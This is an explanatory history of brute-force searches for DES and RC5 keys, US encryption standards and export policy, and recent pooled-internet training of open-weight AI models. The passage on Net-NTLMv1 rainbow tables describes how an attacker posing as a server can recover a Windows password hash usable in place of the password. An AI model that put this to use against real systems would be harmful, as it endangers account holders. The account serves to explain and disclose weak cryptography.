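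*The crime of distributed computing* (Harrison, 2001) gives McOwen's account of what followed. Administrators noticed the traffic over the Christmas holidays, though it amounted to about one e-mail a day. The college suspended him in January 2000, and he resigned soon after and thought the matter closed. In June 2001 a state investigator told him that he had been under investigation for computer crime for 18 months. In October prosecutors charged him with one count of computer theft and seven of computer trespass, one for each office where he had installed the client. Each count carried up to 15 years in prison and a $50,000 fine, so he faced a maximum of 120 years.

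The state claimed the client had used $415,000 of bandwidth, at 59 cents a second. That rate adds up to $415,000 in just over eight days, but the client had been on the machines for about six months. Prosecutors later backed away from the figure.

They also argued that McOwen wanted the $1,000 that distributed.net had promised the finder. The indictment mentioned 500 PCs. If each had tested a million keys a second, day and night, for six months, they would have covered about 0.04 per cent of the keyspace, making his expected winnings roughly 40 cents.

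The state's better argument was that McOwen lacked permission. Its spokesman said that the college's written rules forbade unauthorised software and that supervisors had repeatedly told McOwen to stop. McOwen said that college officials had agreed to the software. His lawyer, who had received all the state's evidence, had seen no such written rules in it. No court settled the question, because the two sides reached a deal before the trial date of 28 January 2002.

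On 18 January 2002, the Georgia Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Announces Plea and Sentence in State Computer Crime Case* that McOwen had pleaded guilty to all eight felony counts. The judge sentenced him to a year's probation on each count and ordered him to repay the college $2,100 and do 80 hours of community service somewhere without computer access. The EFF presented the deal as a retreat by the state. In *Criminal Charges Settled In Distributed-Computing Case*, Bonisteel (2002) explained that McOwen would have no criminal record under Georgia's First Offender Act. Bonisteel added that in the month DeKalb suspended McOwen, the San Diego Supercomputer Center was issuing press releases about its own contribution to the same search.

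McOwen's case was unusual, but a volunteer search depends on large numbers of people, and anyone running the client on a work computer now had to wonder whether their employer would consider it theft.

### The 72-bit search

Distributed.net began work on RSA's 72-bit RC5 message on 3 December 2002. RSA ended its contests in May 2007, and distributed.net has sponsored the prize privately since then, according to *Project RC5*.

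Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that draw the pictures in computer games, now do more than 95 per cent of each day's testing. They suit key search because they do thousands of simple calculations at once. Some volunteers take part through Moo! Wrapper, which connects the search to BOINC, a general system for volunteer computing. In May 2026 its 1,178 active users were testing 1.18 trillion keys a second, according to BOINC Projects' *Moo! Wrapper*. That is more than four times the best speed of the whole network in the 64-bit search.

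The project had searched 15.691 per cent of the keys by 18 March 2026, according to its own statistics. BOINC Projects gives a figure of 5.9 per cent for 2025, but the network had already passed that level by April 2020.

The current speed takes some working out, because the most easily found figure is misleading. *Verifiable brute force strength*, a collection of measured search speeds, lists the project at 902 billion keys a second in January 2025. That is the average since 2002, including the six years before anyone used GPUs. But it does give the total tested by 24 January 2025, which was 13.35 per cent of the keyspace. Over the following 418 days the network covered another 2.34 per cent:

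0.0234 × 2^72 / (418 × 86,400 seconds) = about 3.06 trillion keys a second

At that speed, searching the remaining 84.3 per cent would take about 41 years, until 2067. On average, finding the key would take about 21 years, and the chance of finding it in the next year is about 2.4 per cent. The 902 billion figure would give about 140 years for the full remaining search.

If the government had set its export limit at 72 bits, volunteers would still not have found a key after more than 23 years. But their failure would not have proved the limit safe. Bitcoin miners, who compete for money using custom chips, made 788 quintillion guesses a second in January 2025, according to *Verifiable brute force strength*. Their chips can do only Bitcoin's calculation, but a network of RC5 chips guessing at the same rate would try every 72-bit key in six seconds.

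### Why 128 bits is out of reach

The same network, at the same speed, would need these times to try every key:

| Key length | Time to try every key |
|---|---|
| 56 bits | 6.5 hours |
| 64 bits | 10 weeks |
| 72 bits | 49 years |
| 80 bits | 12,500 years |
| 128 bits | 3.5 quintillion years |

The last figure is about 250 million times the age of the universe. Search speed grows only in proportion to the number of volunteers, and a 128-bit key has 2^56 times as many possible values as a 72-bit key. To search them all in 49 years, distributed.net would need to be about 72 quadrillion times its present size, a factor equal to the number of possible DES keys.

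If all eight billion people on Earth joined and each contributed as much as the average active user of Moo! Wrapper, about a billion keys a second, the search would take 1.3 trillion years, roughly a hundred times the age of the universe. Even at the combined speed of all Bitcoin miners, it would take 13.7 billion years.

Faster chips could in principle make a 128-bit search feasible, which recruiting more volunteers cannot, but it would take a long time. The network would have to double its speed 56 times to search for a 128-bit key in the time it now needs for a 72-bit one. If computing power doubled every 18 months, as Blaze and colleagues assumed in 1996, that would take 84 years. But the network is only about 11 times as fast as it was at its peak in the 64-bit search, and at that rate of improvement the 56 doublings would take more than 350 years.

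RSA's three RC5 challenges all encrypted each block of text in 12 rounds and differed only in whether the key was seven, eight or nine bytes long. Going from the shortest key to the longest multiplied the searcher's work by 65,536, but the user had only two more bytes to store and, at most, slightly more work in preparing the key once.

Longer keys take little more computation to use than shorter ones. *Verifiable brute force strength* reports tests in which a ThinkPad laptop produced about 1.5 million random 128-bit keys a second. Using the Advanced Encryption Standard with a 128-bit key, the same laptop encrypted about 6 gigabytes a second, roughly the size of a feature film. The encryption test used the fastest way of applying the cipher, which is not secure, but it gives the right idea of the speed. A legal limit of 56 bits therefore saved users almost no computing time but spared anyone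 trying to read their messages an enormous amount of work.

### DES on a single graphics card

In 2006, while the volunteers were still searching for the 72-bit key, German researchers built COPACOBANA, a single machine that could find a DES key in under nine days on average. It used 120 cheap FPGAs and cost less than $10,000. It was about half as fast as the EFF's machine, at a twenty-fifth of the price. SciEngines' *A Codebreaker for DES and other Ciphers* puts the machine's limit at keys of roughly 64 bits and states that it cannot in general break triple DES or AES.

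Hashcat, a password-guessing program, has been able to search for DES keys on ordinary graphics cards since August 2016. In January 2025, users of its forum posted speeds for a new gaming card in *[Benchmark] GeForce RTX 5090*. In the test closest to a DES search, which guesses passwords in an old Windows format using one DES encryption per guess, the card made between 184 and 210 billion guesses a second. In January 1999, the EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs together averaged 199 billion keys a second.

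| Year | Equipment | Keys a second | Average time to find a DES key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | EFF's machine | 92 billion | 4.5 days |
| 1999 | EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 199 billion | 2.1 days |
| 2006 | COPACOBANA | at least 46 billion | under 9 days |
| 2025 | One RTX 5090 card | 184–210 billion | 2.0–2.3 days |

Users on the forum warned that these runs were untuned, and one user later got noticeably higher speeds. The card would therefore probably take less time than the table shows.

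In one special case, an attacker can do most of the search in advance, using Martin Hellman's 1980 shortcut. The shortcut works only if the same text is encrypted each time. An old Windows login protocol, Net-NTLMv1, has the user's computer encrypt a short text from the server with DES keys made from the user's password, so an attacker who poses as the server can always send the same text.

Google's security firm Mandiant computed rainbow tables for Net-NTLMv1 and released them for free in January 2026. Losby (2026) wrote in *Closing the Door on Net-NTLMv1* that anyone could use them to recover a key in under 12 hours on hardware costing less than $600. As Knecht (2026) explained in *Into The Rainbow*, Mandiant's computers built each chain by encrypting a fixed text with a starting key, turning the result into another key and repeating this 881,688 times, then stored only the first and last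 keys. They built about 549 billion chains. The chains overlap, so Mandiant had to do 6.7 times the work of a full search to cover 99.9 per cent of the keys. But the tables take up only 8.8 terabytes, whereas a complete list of keys and results would need more than 1,000 petabytes, over 100,000 times as much.

To find a key, the attacker works out where a chain containing the intercepted text could end, looks for those endings in the tables, and recomputes the chains that match. Knecht did this in about an hour with one RTX 3080 Ti gaming card and two fast disk drives. A login involves three DES keys, but the third has only two unknown bytes and takes almost no time to find, so recovering the whole password hash takes about two hours. Windows accepts that hash in place of the password. The tables don't work for any other text, so an attacker would still have to search for the key.

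Losby gave much the same reason for publishing as the EFF had in 1998. Experts had known for more than two decades that the protocol was insecure, but Mandiant's consultants kept finding it in use, partly because nobody had shown its users an immediate risk.

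## What changed in US encryption standards and export rules

In January 1997 federal agencies still relied on DES to protect sensitive unclassified data, and companies could export it freely only if they promised key recovery. Three years later the government had approved a standard that confined DES to old systems, and it let companies sell ciphers of any key length to private customers in almost every country. All the successful DES searches took place between those dates, but the timing alone does not show that they caused either change.

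Official documents link the DES cracking contests to only one policy decision. In January 1999 NIST, the standards institute that published DES when it was called NBS, cited the EFF's machine when it withdrew its support for DES in many uses. But NIST had begun planning a successor before RSA opened its first contest, and officials gave other reasons for relaxing the export rules.

| Date | Government decision | Nearest DES search |
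|---|---|---|
| 2 January 1997 | NIST announces plans for a successor to DES | 26 days before RSA's first contest |
| 12 September 1997 | NIST asks for candidate ciphers | 87 days after DESCHALL's win |
| 16 September 1998 | White House drops key recovery plans for 56-bit exports | 63 days after the EFF machine's win |
| 15 January 1999 | NIST withdraws support for DES in many uses | 6 months after the machine's win, 4 days before the joint win |
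| 5 November 1999 | NIST confines DES to old systems | 9 months after the joint win |
| 14 January 2000 | Government frees exports of any key length to private users | a year after the joint win |
| 26 November 2001 | NIST publishes the Advanced Encryption Standard | nearly 3 years after the joint win |
| 19 May 2005 | NIST withdraws DES | 6 years after the joint win |

### The successor to DES

NIST had to review DES every five years. After the 1993 review, it wrote in *Revision of FIPS 46-1 DES as FIPS 46-2* that the cipher would be over twenty years old by the next review, in 1998, and that it would then consider stronger alternatives. Planning for the new standard started in 1996, according to *Prepared Remarks*, notes for a government speech about the standard.

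NIST made the plan public in *Announcing Development of a Federal Information Processing Standard for Advanced Encryption Standard* (1997). An official signed the notice on 16 December 1996, and it appeared on 2 January 1997. Its docket number begins 960924, which seems to be a date. If so, the file was opened on 24 September 1996, a week before Peter Trei posted his fast DES program to the cypherpunks list.

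NIST wrote that DES would "continue to be of sufficient strength for many applications". It noted that many institutions had invested heavily in DES equipment and expected the move to a new standard to take several years. In September 1997, nearly three months after DESCHALL found its key, NIST repeated this almost word for word in *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for the Advanced Encryption Standard* (1997). It did not mention the DESCHALL search when it explained why it wanted a new cipher. It added that the cipher should be at least as strong as triple DES, and that agencies might need a stopgap if the choice took too long. Candidates had to accept keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits, the same lengths RSA named in the message that the EFF's machine decrypted the following July.

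Cryptographers had submitted 21 ciphers by the 15 June 1998 deadline, a month before the machine's win, and 15 of them met the requirements. NIST cut the list to five in August 1999 and chose Rijndael, a Belgian design, in October 2000. By then NIST had received more than 1,400 pages of comment, according to Route Fifty's *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (2001). RSA gave the NIST team an award, although its own cipher had lost. NIST published Rijndael as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) on 26 November 2001.

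The searches do not seem to have shortened the process of choosing a new standard, which took almost five years. In January 1999, NIST knew of the machine's result but still expected the new standard to be some way off, because cryptographers need a long time to gain confidence in a cipher.

### Why NIST turned against DES in 1999

After DESCHALL's win, NIST told agencies that DES was still adequate for many uses if they used it properly, and that anyone who needed more security could use triple DES. Michael Wiener had worried about this sort of reaction. In an update to his 1993 paper, he wrote that the volunteers had usefully shown the public how vulnerable DES was. But he thought they might also have left the false impression that an attacker could do little better than use a large number of ordinary computers.

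The EFF's machine changed NIST's advice within two months. In *Cryptography Standards and Infrastructures for the Twenty-First Century* (1998), a bulletin published that September, NIST recalled that the winners of 1997 had needed tens of thousands of computers and months of work to break one message. It then described the EFF's machine, which had 27 boards of 64 chips each, and concluded that "a single determined attacker" could apparently build one. It suggested that organisations might wish to consider moving to triple DES. One option for the standard itself was to recommend triple DES for highly sensitive data and data that had to stay secret for a long time.

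Four months later, on 15 January 1999, NIST proposed a revised standard that included triple DES. In its notice in the Federal Register (1999), the government's official journal, it wrote that it could "no longer support the use of the DES for many applications" in light of the attack by the $250,000 machine.

In the rest of the notice, which Young forwarded to a mailing list the same day, NIST gave a better explanation of the role of luck than Congress had heard in 1997. NIST noted that the machine had tested only a quarter of the keys in its 56 hours, so an average search would take twice as long. It recommended using triple DES in all new systems that handled sensitive data and planning the conversion of existing ones, starting with the most critical. It said DES might still be adequate for information that soon loses its value.

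The five-year review of DES was due in December 1998, so NIST would probably have published something about the standard that winter even if nobody had built a machine to crack it. The joint search by the machine and the volunteers ended four days after the notice appeared, so it could not have influenced the proposal. The EFF announced the result in its newsletter, *EFFector* (1999), as the "final nail in coffin" of DES, but DES remained a federal standard for another six years and four months.

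### Whether officials credited the volunteers

NIST described the volunteers several times in these documents but did not name DESCHALL or distributed.net, or give their work as a reason to act. In the January 1999 notice, it mentioned "the first exhaustion of a DES key" only to recall that it had still considered DES adequate afterwards. In the September 1998 bulletin, it used the volunteers as a contrast to show how much easier the attack had become. William Burr of NIST gave them one sentence in *Data Encryption Standard*, a history written around 2000, saying that "a large network of computers" had cracked a message in about five months. NIST did not mention distributed.net's search of early 1998 in any of these texts.

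NIST did not mention the volunteers when it approved the revised standard in November 1999. Its notice, *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999), dated the first reports of successful key searches to 1998, a year too late, and cited only a "hardware based" attack. By then, volunteers' PCs had tested most of the keys in the fastest search anyone had publicly run.

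This was reasonable, if ungenerous, because a standards institute has to advise on the cheapest attack, and the machine was far cheaper than the network. The volunteers came closest to official credit in July 1997, when the House Committee on International Relations cited DESCHALL as proof that the export law was out of date.

### Triple DES and the withdrawal of DES

The revised standard took effect on 25 March 2000. It made triple DES the government's preferred cipher and allowed single DES only in existing systems. Even for those, NIST told agencies to buy triple DES equipment where they could and run it as single DES. This works because triple DES encrypts a block with one key, decrypts the result with a second and encrypts it again with a third. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and leave single DES. An agency could therefore switch to triple DES later just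 by changing the keys.

Burr writes that NBS and IBM's Walter Tuchman already knew in the 1970s that users could lengthen the key by running DES three times, but that the bureau did not stress this when critics complained about the 56-bit key. Some of the more sensitive users had switched to triple DES years before the EFF built its machine, according to eWeek's *We Owe Much to DES*.

In July 2004 NIST (2004) proposed to withdraw DES because it was vulnerable to "massive, parallel computations", which describes the volunteers' searches as well as the machine's. Fifteen organisations and individuals replied. Seven supported the withdrawal, and five did not oppose it but raised questions about the transition or wanted the specifications kept available. Three opposed it because of the money they and others had invested in DES. One respondent pointed out that the entertainment industry used DES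 to protect broadcasts and digital television signals. In the Federal Register (2005), NIST answered that private organisations could keep using the specifications, which it would leave on its website marked as inadequate for federal data. The withdrawal took effect on 19 May 2005.

In *DES*, Trei had responded to the 2004 proposal by noting that it had taken "another 7 years". DES also remained in use as part of triple DES. According to eWeek's *DES Defies Demise*, this was likely to be a relief to the manufacturers that had built DES circuits into hard disks, tape drives and smart cards.

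NIST allowed agencies to encrypt with Triple DES until the end of 2023, and they may still use it to decrypt old data. NIST ended its use for encryption because of the block size, not key search. Triple DES has much longer keys than DES but the same 64-bit blocks, so after about 2^32 blocks (34 gigabytes) under one set of keys, two encrypted blocks are likely to match by chance. In common ways of using the cipher, each match reveals something about the plaintext. AES has 128-bit blocks, so matches become likely only after an impractically large amount of data.

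### How Diffie's prediction fared

In July 1998, in the foreword to the EFF's book, Diffie predicted that even the most convincing proof that DES was insecure would not outweigh the world's investment in DES equipment. People would persuade themselves that it was good enough, he wrote, and DES would "go on pretending to protect information for decades to come".

He was right about the reason, since opponents of withdrawal used that argument six years later. He was also right about the time. In 2006 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, warned in *Security Implications of Using the Data Encryption Standard (DES)* that many people still relied on the cipher more than eight years after the EFF had broken it. In January 2026 Mandiant was still trying to get its clients to give up Net-NTLMv1. NIST could tell federal agencies to stop using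 DES, but it had no power to tell anyone else.

### The export rules of 1998 and 2000

The permission to export 56-bit products in return for key recovery plans was due to expire on 31 December 1998, so the government had to decide that year what would replace it. In March Vice President Gore asked his staff to intensify their talks with industry, and on 16 September he announced the result.

The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) announced a new policy that let companies export 56-bit products, after a single technical review, to anyone outside seven countries that the government listed as supporters of terrorism. Companies no longer had to file key recovery plans. They could also send products of any key length to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and to insurers, health organisations and online merchants in about 45 countries. Banks in those countries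 could already receive such products.

William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, presented the 56-bit change as small, saying at the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998) that the government was making a two-year "window" permanent. The rule that put the policy into force, published in the Federal Register (1998), took effect on the last day of the old permission. Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the change for 56-bit products in *New Crypto Regs* (1998) but called the relief limited. A company generally still needed a licence to sell a 128-bit product to an ordinary foreign customer.

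NIST and Reinsch's bureau both belonged to the Commerce Department, and in the same month one warned that a single attacker could break DES while the other permanently allowed its export. The two positions were compatible, because there was little reason to keep a cipher from foreigners if a small group could break it in days. No official gave this reason in public, so it remains a guess about the department's motives.

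The White House had promised to review the policy after a year, and exactly a year later it released *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999). The Bureau of Export Administration issued the detailed rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), on 14 January 2000. After one technical review, companies could export products of any key length to individuals, firms and other private users everywhere except the seven listed countries. They could also export widely sold retail products to foreign governments. That July the White House removed the remaining distinction between government and private customers for the European Union and eight other countries.

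The 2000 rule also eased the export restrictions that had led DESCHALL to turn away foreign volunteers and the EFF to print its machine's source code in a book rather than post it online. Anyone could now post freely available encryption source code on the internet without checking who downloaded it, provided they sent the bureau the web address or a copy by the time they posted it.

### Other causes of the export changes

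Software companies had lobbied hard. John Podesta, who ran the talks for the White House, thanked two industry groups by name at the 1998 briefing. HPCwire (2000) reported that the Business Software Alliance had worked on the issue for a decade, and that the White House made its 1999 reversal over the objections of law enforcement and national security agencies. This lobbying is hard to separate from the searches because the alliance had paid for the 1996 report on key lengths, and RSA, which paid for the contests, wanted to sell its 128-bit ciphers abroad.

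The government cited foreign competition when explaining the changes. The Commerce Department's *Commerce Updates Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1998) listed the competitiveness of American business among the aims of that year's rule. In 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration noted companies' fears that the European Union might let encryption move freely among its members, and it promised to protect American exporters if that happened. The White House gave the same reason for the changes of July 2000. This was a change of position, because in 1996 the President had ruled out foreign availability as an argument against the controls.

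A court case explains the new treatment of source code better than the key searches do. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, sued the government in 1995 with the EFF's support. On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled two to one that the controls on source code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The White House announced its new policy four months later. The court then agreed to rehear the case before more judges, which set the panel's decision aside, but the government freed source code before the rehearing. The bureau's rule said the change was meant to take account of "open source" software development. Without the change, though, the government would have had to defend controls at the rehearing that one panel had already found unconstitutional.

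The failure of key recovery mattered most for 56-bit products. The government had described 56-bit exports in the Federal Register (1996) as a transitional measure to give industry time to build a key recovery system. By September 1998 more than 60 companies had filed plans, up from 40 a year earlier, but the White House was still referring to what would happen "once the products are ready for market". After two years, the policy had produced little more than promises that companies made in return for export permits.

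The searches may have helped undermine this bargain, because a permit to export DES was worth less once people knew how cheaply it could be broken. But the number of plans kept rising after DESCHALL's win, which is evidence against this.

### How much the searches changed

The searches did not force the government to replace DES, since NIST announced AES before the first contest opened. There is no evidence that they forced the export changes either. The 1998 decision came when the old permission was running out, and the 1999 decision came on the date set for a review. Officials from the White House, the Justice Department, the FBI, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon spoke at the 1998 briefing, and none mentioned a key search. Their silence is weak evidence, however, because administration officials had told Congress that breaking DES took thousands of computers and had little reason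 to mention searches that had shown otherwise.

There is a good case that the searches hastened a change in the encryption standards that was already under way. Without the EFF's machine, NIST would probably have added triple DES to the standard in 1999 anyway, because the banking industry's specification for it was nearly ready and NIST was already offering it as an option. But NIST had called DES strong enough for many applications as late as September 1997, and it might well have let agencies go on buying DES systems until AES was ready in November 2001. If so, the machine brought the end of new DES systems forward by up to three years. The volunteers contributed indirectly at best, since NIST did not change its advice after either of their wins and the EFF had started its project before DESCHALL began.

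On exports, the evidence shows at most a change in what officials could credibly say. In March 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department still cited the volunteers' effort to senators as a sign of how hard DES was to break. When he spoke at the White House briefing in September, he did not mention it. The FBI's representative asked instead for a technical support centre to help police deal with encryption. That month NIST published its bulletin about the single determined attacker, so any official who repeated Litt's argument would have contradicted the government's own standards institute.

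## Pooled home computers and open-weight AI models, 2024–2026

Since 2024 several groups have trained AI models on computers pooled over the internet, much as DESCHALL and distributed.net pooled PCs to search for DES keys. The largest of these models has 72 billion parameters and performs about as well as one that Meta released in 2023. Home computers did little of this training, which is much harder to share among strangers than a key search. The biggest projects have relied on servers full of data-centre chips. Home computers are better suited to running finished models, and tens of thousands of gaming PCs already do so for pay.

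### Training, inference and the four properties of a key search

A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. Training sets those numbers. The computer feeds the model a batch of text, divided into short pieces called tokens, and measures how wrong its predictions are. It then works out how far to nudge each parameter to reduce the error. This list of nudges is the gradient. The computer applies it and moves on to the next batch, often hundreds of thousands of times. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question. A model is called open-weight if its developer has published the parameters, which lets anyone with a powerful enough machine run it.

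Four properties made a DES search easy to share. AI training lacks all four, and inference often has the first two.

| | DES key search | AI training | AI inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for other machines' results | none | after every batch, or every few dozen | none if the model fits on one machine |
| Size of messages | a few hundred bytes per half-hour | gigabytes or terabytes per exchange | the text of a question and answer |
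| Checking a stranger's work | one decryption for a claimed key | testing whether the model improved | as little as a hundredth of the work |
| End of the job | the correct key | the organisers' budget runs out | each question ends separately |

### Five thousand years over home connections

In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated what would happen if home computers trained a large model in the ordinary way. Its example in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. The developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which comes to some 235,000 updates. For every update, each computer has to send its gradient and receive the combined one, at 32 bits per parameter. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second:

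2 × 671 billion × 32 bits / 60 Mbps = about 8 days per update

235,000 updates × 8 days = about 5,000 years

DESCHALL's server managed 10,000 clients over a 28.8 kbps line, with room for about 650 bytes per call. A 60 Mbps line is about 2,000 times as fast, but a single DeepSeek-V3 gradient is 2.7 terabytes, about four billion times the size of one of those calls. At 60 Mbps, home computers could keep a model of up to about 600 million parameters synchronised in under ten minutes per update.

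Nobody trains this way over the internet, so the 5,000 years is a starting point rather than a forecast. Researchers have found three main ways to cut the traffic. With DiLoCo, each machine trains alone on many batches and then sends only the total change to the model. In the original tests, machines trained on up to 500 batches between exchanges with a small loss of quality. Machines can also round the numbers they send to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes and save the rest for later rounds.

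Reducing communication between machines makes the training less efficient. Going from one machine to eight under DiLoCo has about the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend, Epoch AI estimated that 10,000 machines would need six times as much computation as a single data centre for the same result. DESCHALL's 10,000 clients lost almost no efficiency by working separately.

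### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

In October and November 2024, the company Prime Intellect and its partners trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens in 42 days. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes up to 14 servers working at once on three continents, each with eight H100s, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip of the time. Each server trained alone for 100 batches, which took 38 minutes, and then exchanged its changes to the model with the others. The exchange typically took under two minutes within the United States and nearly eight minutes worldwide. Because the servers exchanged changes only once per 100 batches and used 8 bits per number instead of 32, they sent 400 times less data than in ordinary training.

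Dropouts were a bigger problem in model training than in a key search. If a DESCHALL client disappeared, the server only had to hand out its block of keys again. INTELLECT-1's organisers had to go back to a saved copy of the model when four of its twelve servers failed at the same time.

INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models of early 2023, also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 35.1 and 46.9 per cent. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledged that INTELLECT-1 lagged behind the best models, which had been trained on ten times as much text.

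Covenant-72B, finished by March 2026, has seven times as many parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that it trained on 1.1 trillion tokens and that anyone with suitable hardware could join without asking permission. INTELLECT-1 had accepted only approved contributors. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged changes once every 30 batches. Out of every 4,096 numbers they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

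(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) = 146 times less data

Each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication. That communication time is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. After compression, each participant still had to upload about 2 gigabytes and download up to 38 gigabytes from the others. At the stated limit of 500 megabits a second, the download alone could take ten minutes, so the participants' connections were probably much faster.

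Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B of 2023, which had trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on several common-sense tests, including HellaSwag (80.6 against 84.3). Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differed in training data as well as in method. The result is still strong evidence that pooled training works at this size, because a seriously flawed method would not have produced such similar scores.

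### Checking a stranger's work

In a key search, only reports that a block did not contain the key were hard to check. In AI training, every contribution is hard to check because no single result is obviously right. A false report in a key search also did no harm unless the block contained the key, whereas a bad gradient affects every participant's copy of the model. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, calls verifying contributed work a core problem for networks that pay their contributors, who can profit by faking it.

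In the Covenant-72B run, a central validator scored contributions by measuring the model's error on a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's changes. It also compared how much the changes helped on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. Participants whose changes helped more on the other text received a negative score, because they had probably copied someone else's work. Participants submitted an average of 24 contributions per round. The validator used at most 20 and scaled them so that no single one could dominate.

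This process depends on the validator's judgment, and it shows that a contribution helped, but not that the participant did the calculation correctly. The finished model is easier to check because anyone with enough hardware can download it and repeat the tests, though a good score does not prove who trained the model or what data they used.

INTELLECT-2, from May 2025, avoided much of the difficulty by giving strangers only the part of the work that was easy to check. Its organisers started with QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and improved its reasoning by reinforcement learning. In this method a model attempts many problems, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, describe how they divided the work:

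- A trusted cluster of computers did the training and sent out each new version of the model, a 62-gigabyte file that took 14 minutes on average to reach everybody.
- The contributors' machines used it to attempt maths and programming problems. Since each attempt was independent of the others, a slow machine held nobody up.
- Trusted validators checked the attempts, and the network expelled any machine that submitted bad ones.

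The check, called TOPLOC, has each machine record a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it writes an answer. The validator runs the finished answer through the same model and compares fingerprints, which is up to 100 times faster than writing the answer. This catches contributors who secretly use a smaller model. A fixed formula decided which problems each machine received, so that contributors could not choose easy ones.

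Generating attempts at problems is the part of AI training that most resembles a key search. Machines work independently, and a program can check the answer to a maths problem with little computation. Unlike finding the key, however, finding a correct answer does not end the work. Each round of INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 attempts, and the trainers needed failures to compare with the successes. If every attempt at a problem succeeded, or every one failed, the group was almost useless for training and they discarded it.

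The contributors did about four and a half times as much computation as the trusted cluster, but the improvement was small. INTELLECT-2's score on one mathematics competition rose from 76.6 to 78.8 per cent, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, then one of the best open-weight models. On graduate-level science questions it scored 66.8 against DeepSeek-R1's 71.6, and it was slightly worse than QwQ-32B at following instructions. Most of its ability came from Alibaba's original training of QwQ-32B.

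### Who lends the machines

| Project | Parameters | Contributors | Machine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 30 providers, up to 14 servers at once | server with eight H100s |
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | 32 billion, already trained | more than 800 machines | four RTX 3090 gaming cards were enough |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | at least 70 participants, 17 at a time on average | server with eight B200s |

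INTELLECT-1's 30 providers included the AI companies Hugging Face, Arcee AI and Hyperbolic, and the research firm SemiAnalysis. Most of the others appear in the acknowledgements under online nicknames, so some were probably individuals, but they were not contributing ordinary home PCs. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) gives a median rental price of $4.18 an hour for one H100 in May 2026. At that price, an eight-chip server would cost about $34,000 for the 42 days.

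The organisers of Covenant-72B expected each participant to have at least eight B200s, a newer and faster data-centre chip. They paid contributors through a blockchain, the kind of shared public ledger that cryptocurrencies use. The count of 70 participants is a minimum because it is based on blockchain identities, which can change hands.

INTELLECT-2 was more open to hobbyists. Prime Intellect announced that a machine with four RTX 3090 gaming cards could take part, which is still an unusual home computer but one a hobbyist could build. Epoch AI counts more than 800 machines, but the acknowledgements name only 18 contributors. Eight of these are also listed for INTELLECT-1, and one seems to be a co-author of the report. If the INTELLECT-2 list is close to complete, the average contributor ran more than 40 machines. The number of machines is therefore a poor measure of how many people took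 part, as were the 78,000 internet addresses in the DESCHALL search.

Other projects come closer to the volunteer searches of the 1990s. Long describes an earlier run in which volunteers with consumer hardware trained a model of 72.5 million parameters in 22 days. An eight-chip server would have needed more than three months. The organisers admitted only approved volunteers and assumed that their calculations were correct.

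Pluralis Research, the company Long works for, splits the model itself between machines, so a gaming card needs to hold only a slice of it. The machines then have to exchange data while they process each batch, and Pluralis has compressed these exchanges up to a hundredfold. *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece in Fair Observer, reports that in June 2026 the company trained an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of graphics cards, including some in gaming machines. The piece concludes that every major objection to pooled training, including cost and scale, has been "knocked down", but a model little more than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek-V3 does not support that.

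CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, released in 2026, is one of the newest and smallest projects. The model is untrained, with parameters set to random numbers, and the plan is for volunteers to train it together from scratch into an open model. According to the model card, it can't be expected to produce coherent text yet. The card gives two sizes, 657 million and 502 million parameters. The layer dimensions it lists add up to the larger number, while the file sizes fit the smaller one, so the card probably mixes two versions. Either way, the model is close to the 600 million parameters that Epoch AI calculated as the limit for home connections without any of the traffic-saving methods. Households could therefore realistically train it, but it is less than a hundredth the size of Covenant-72B.

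### The thousandfold gap

AI researchers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations on decimal numbers. A run takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10^22. The largest pooled runs that Epoch AI counted in December 2025 took up to ten times as many, about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. By the same formula, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23, which is within the range Epoch AI had already counted.

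*Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that Meta trained its open-weight model Llama 3, which has up to 405 billion parameters, on 16,000 H100 GPUs, while INTELLECT-1 never used more than 112.

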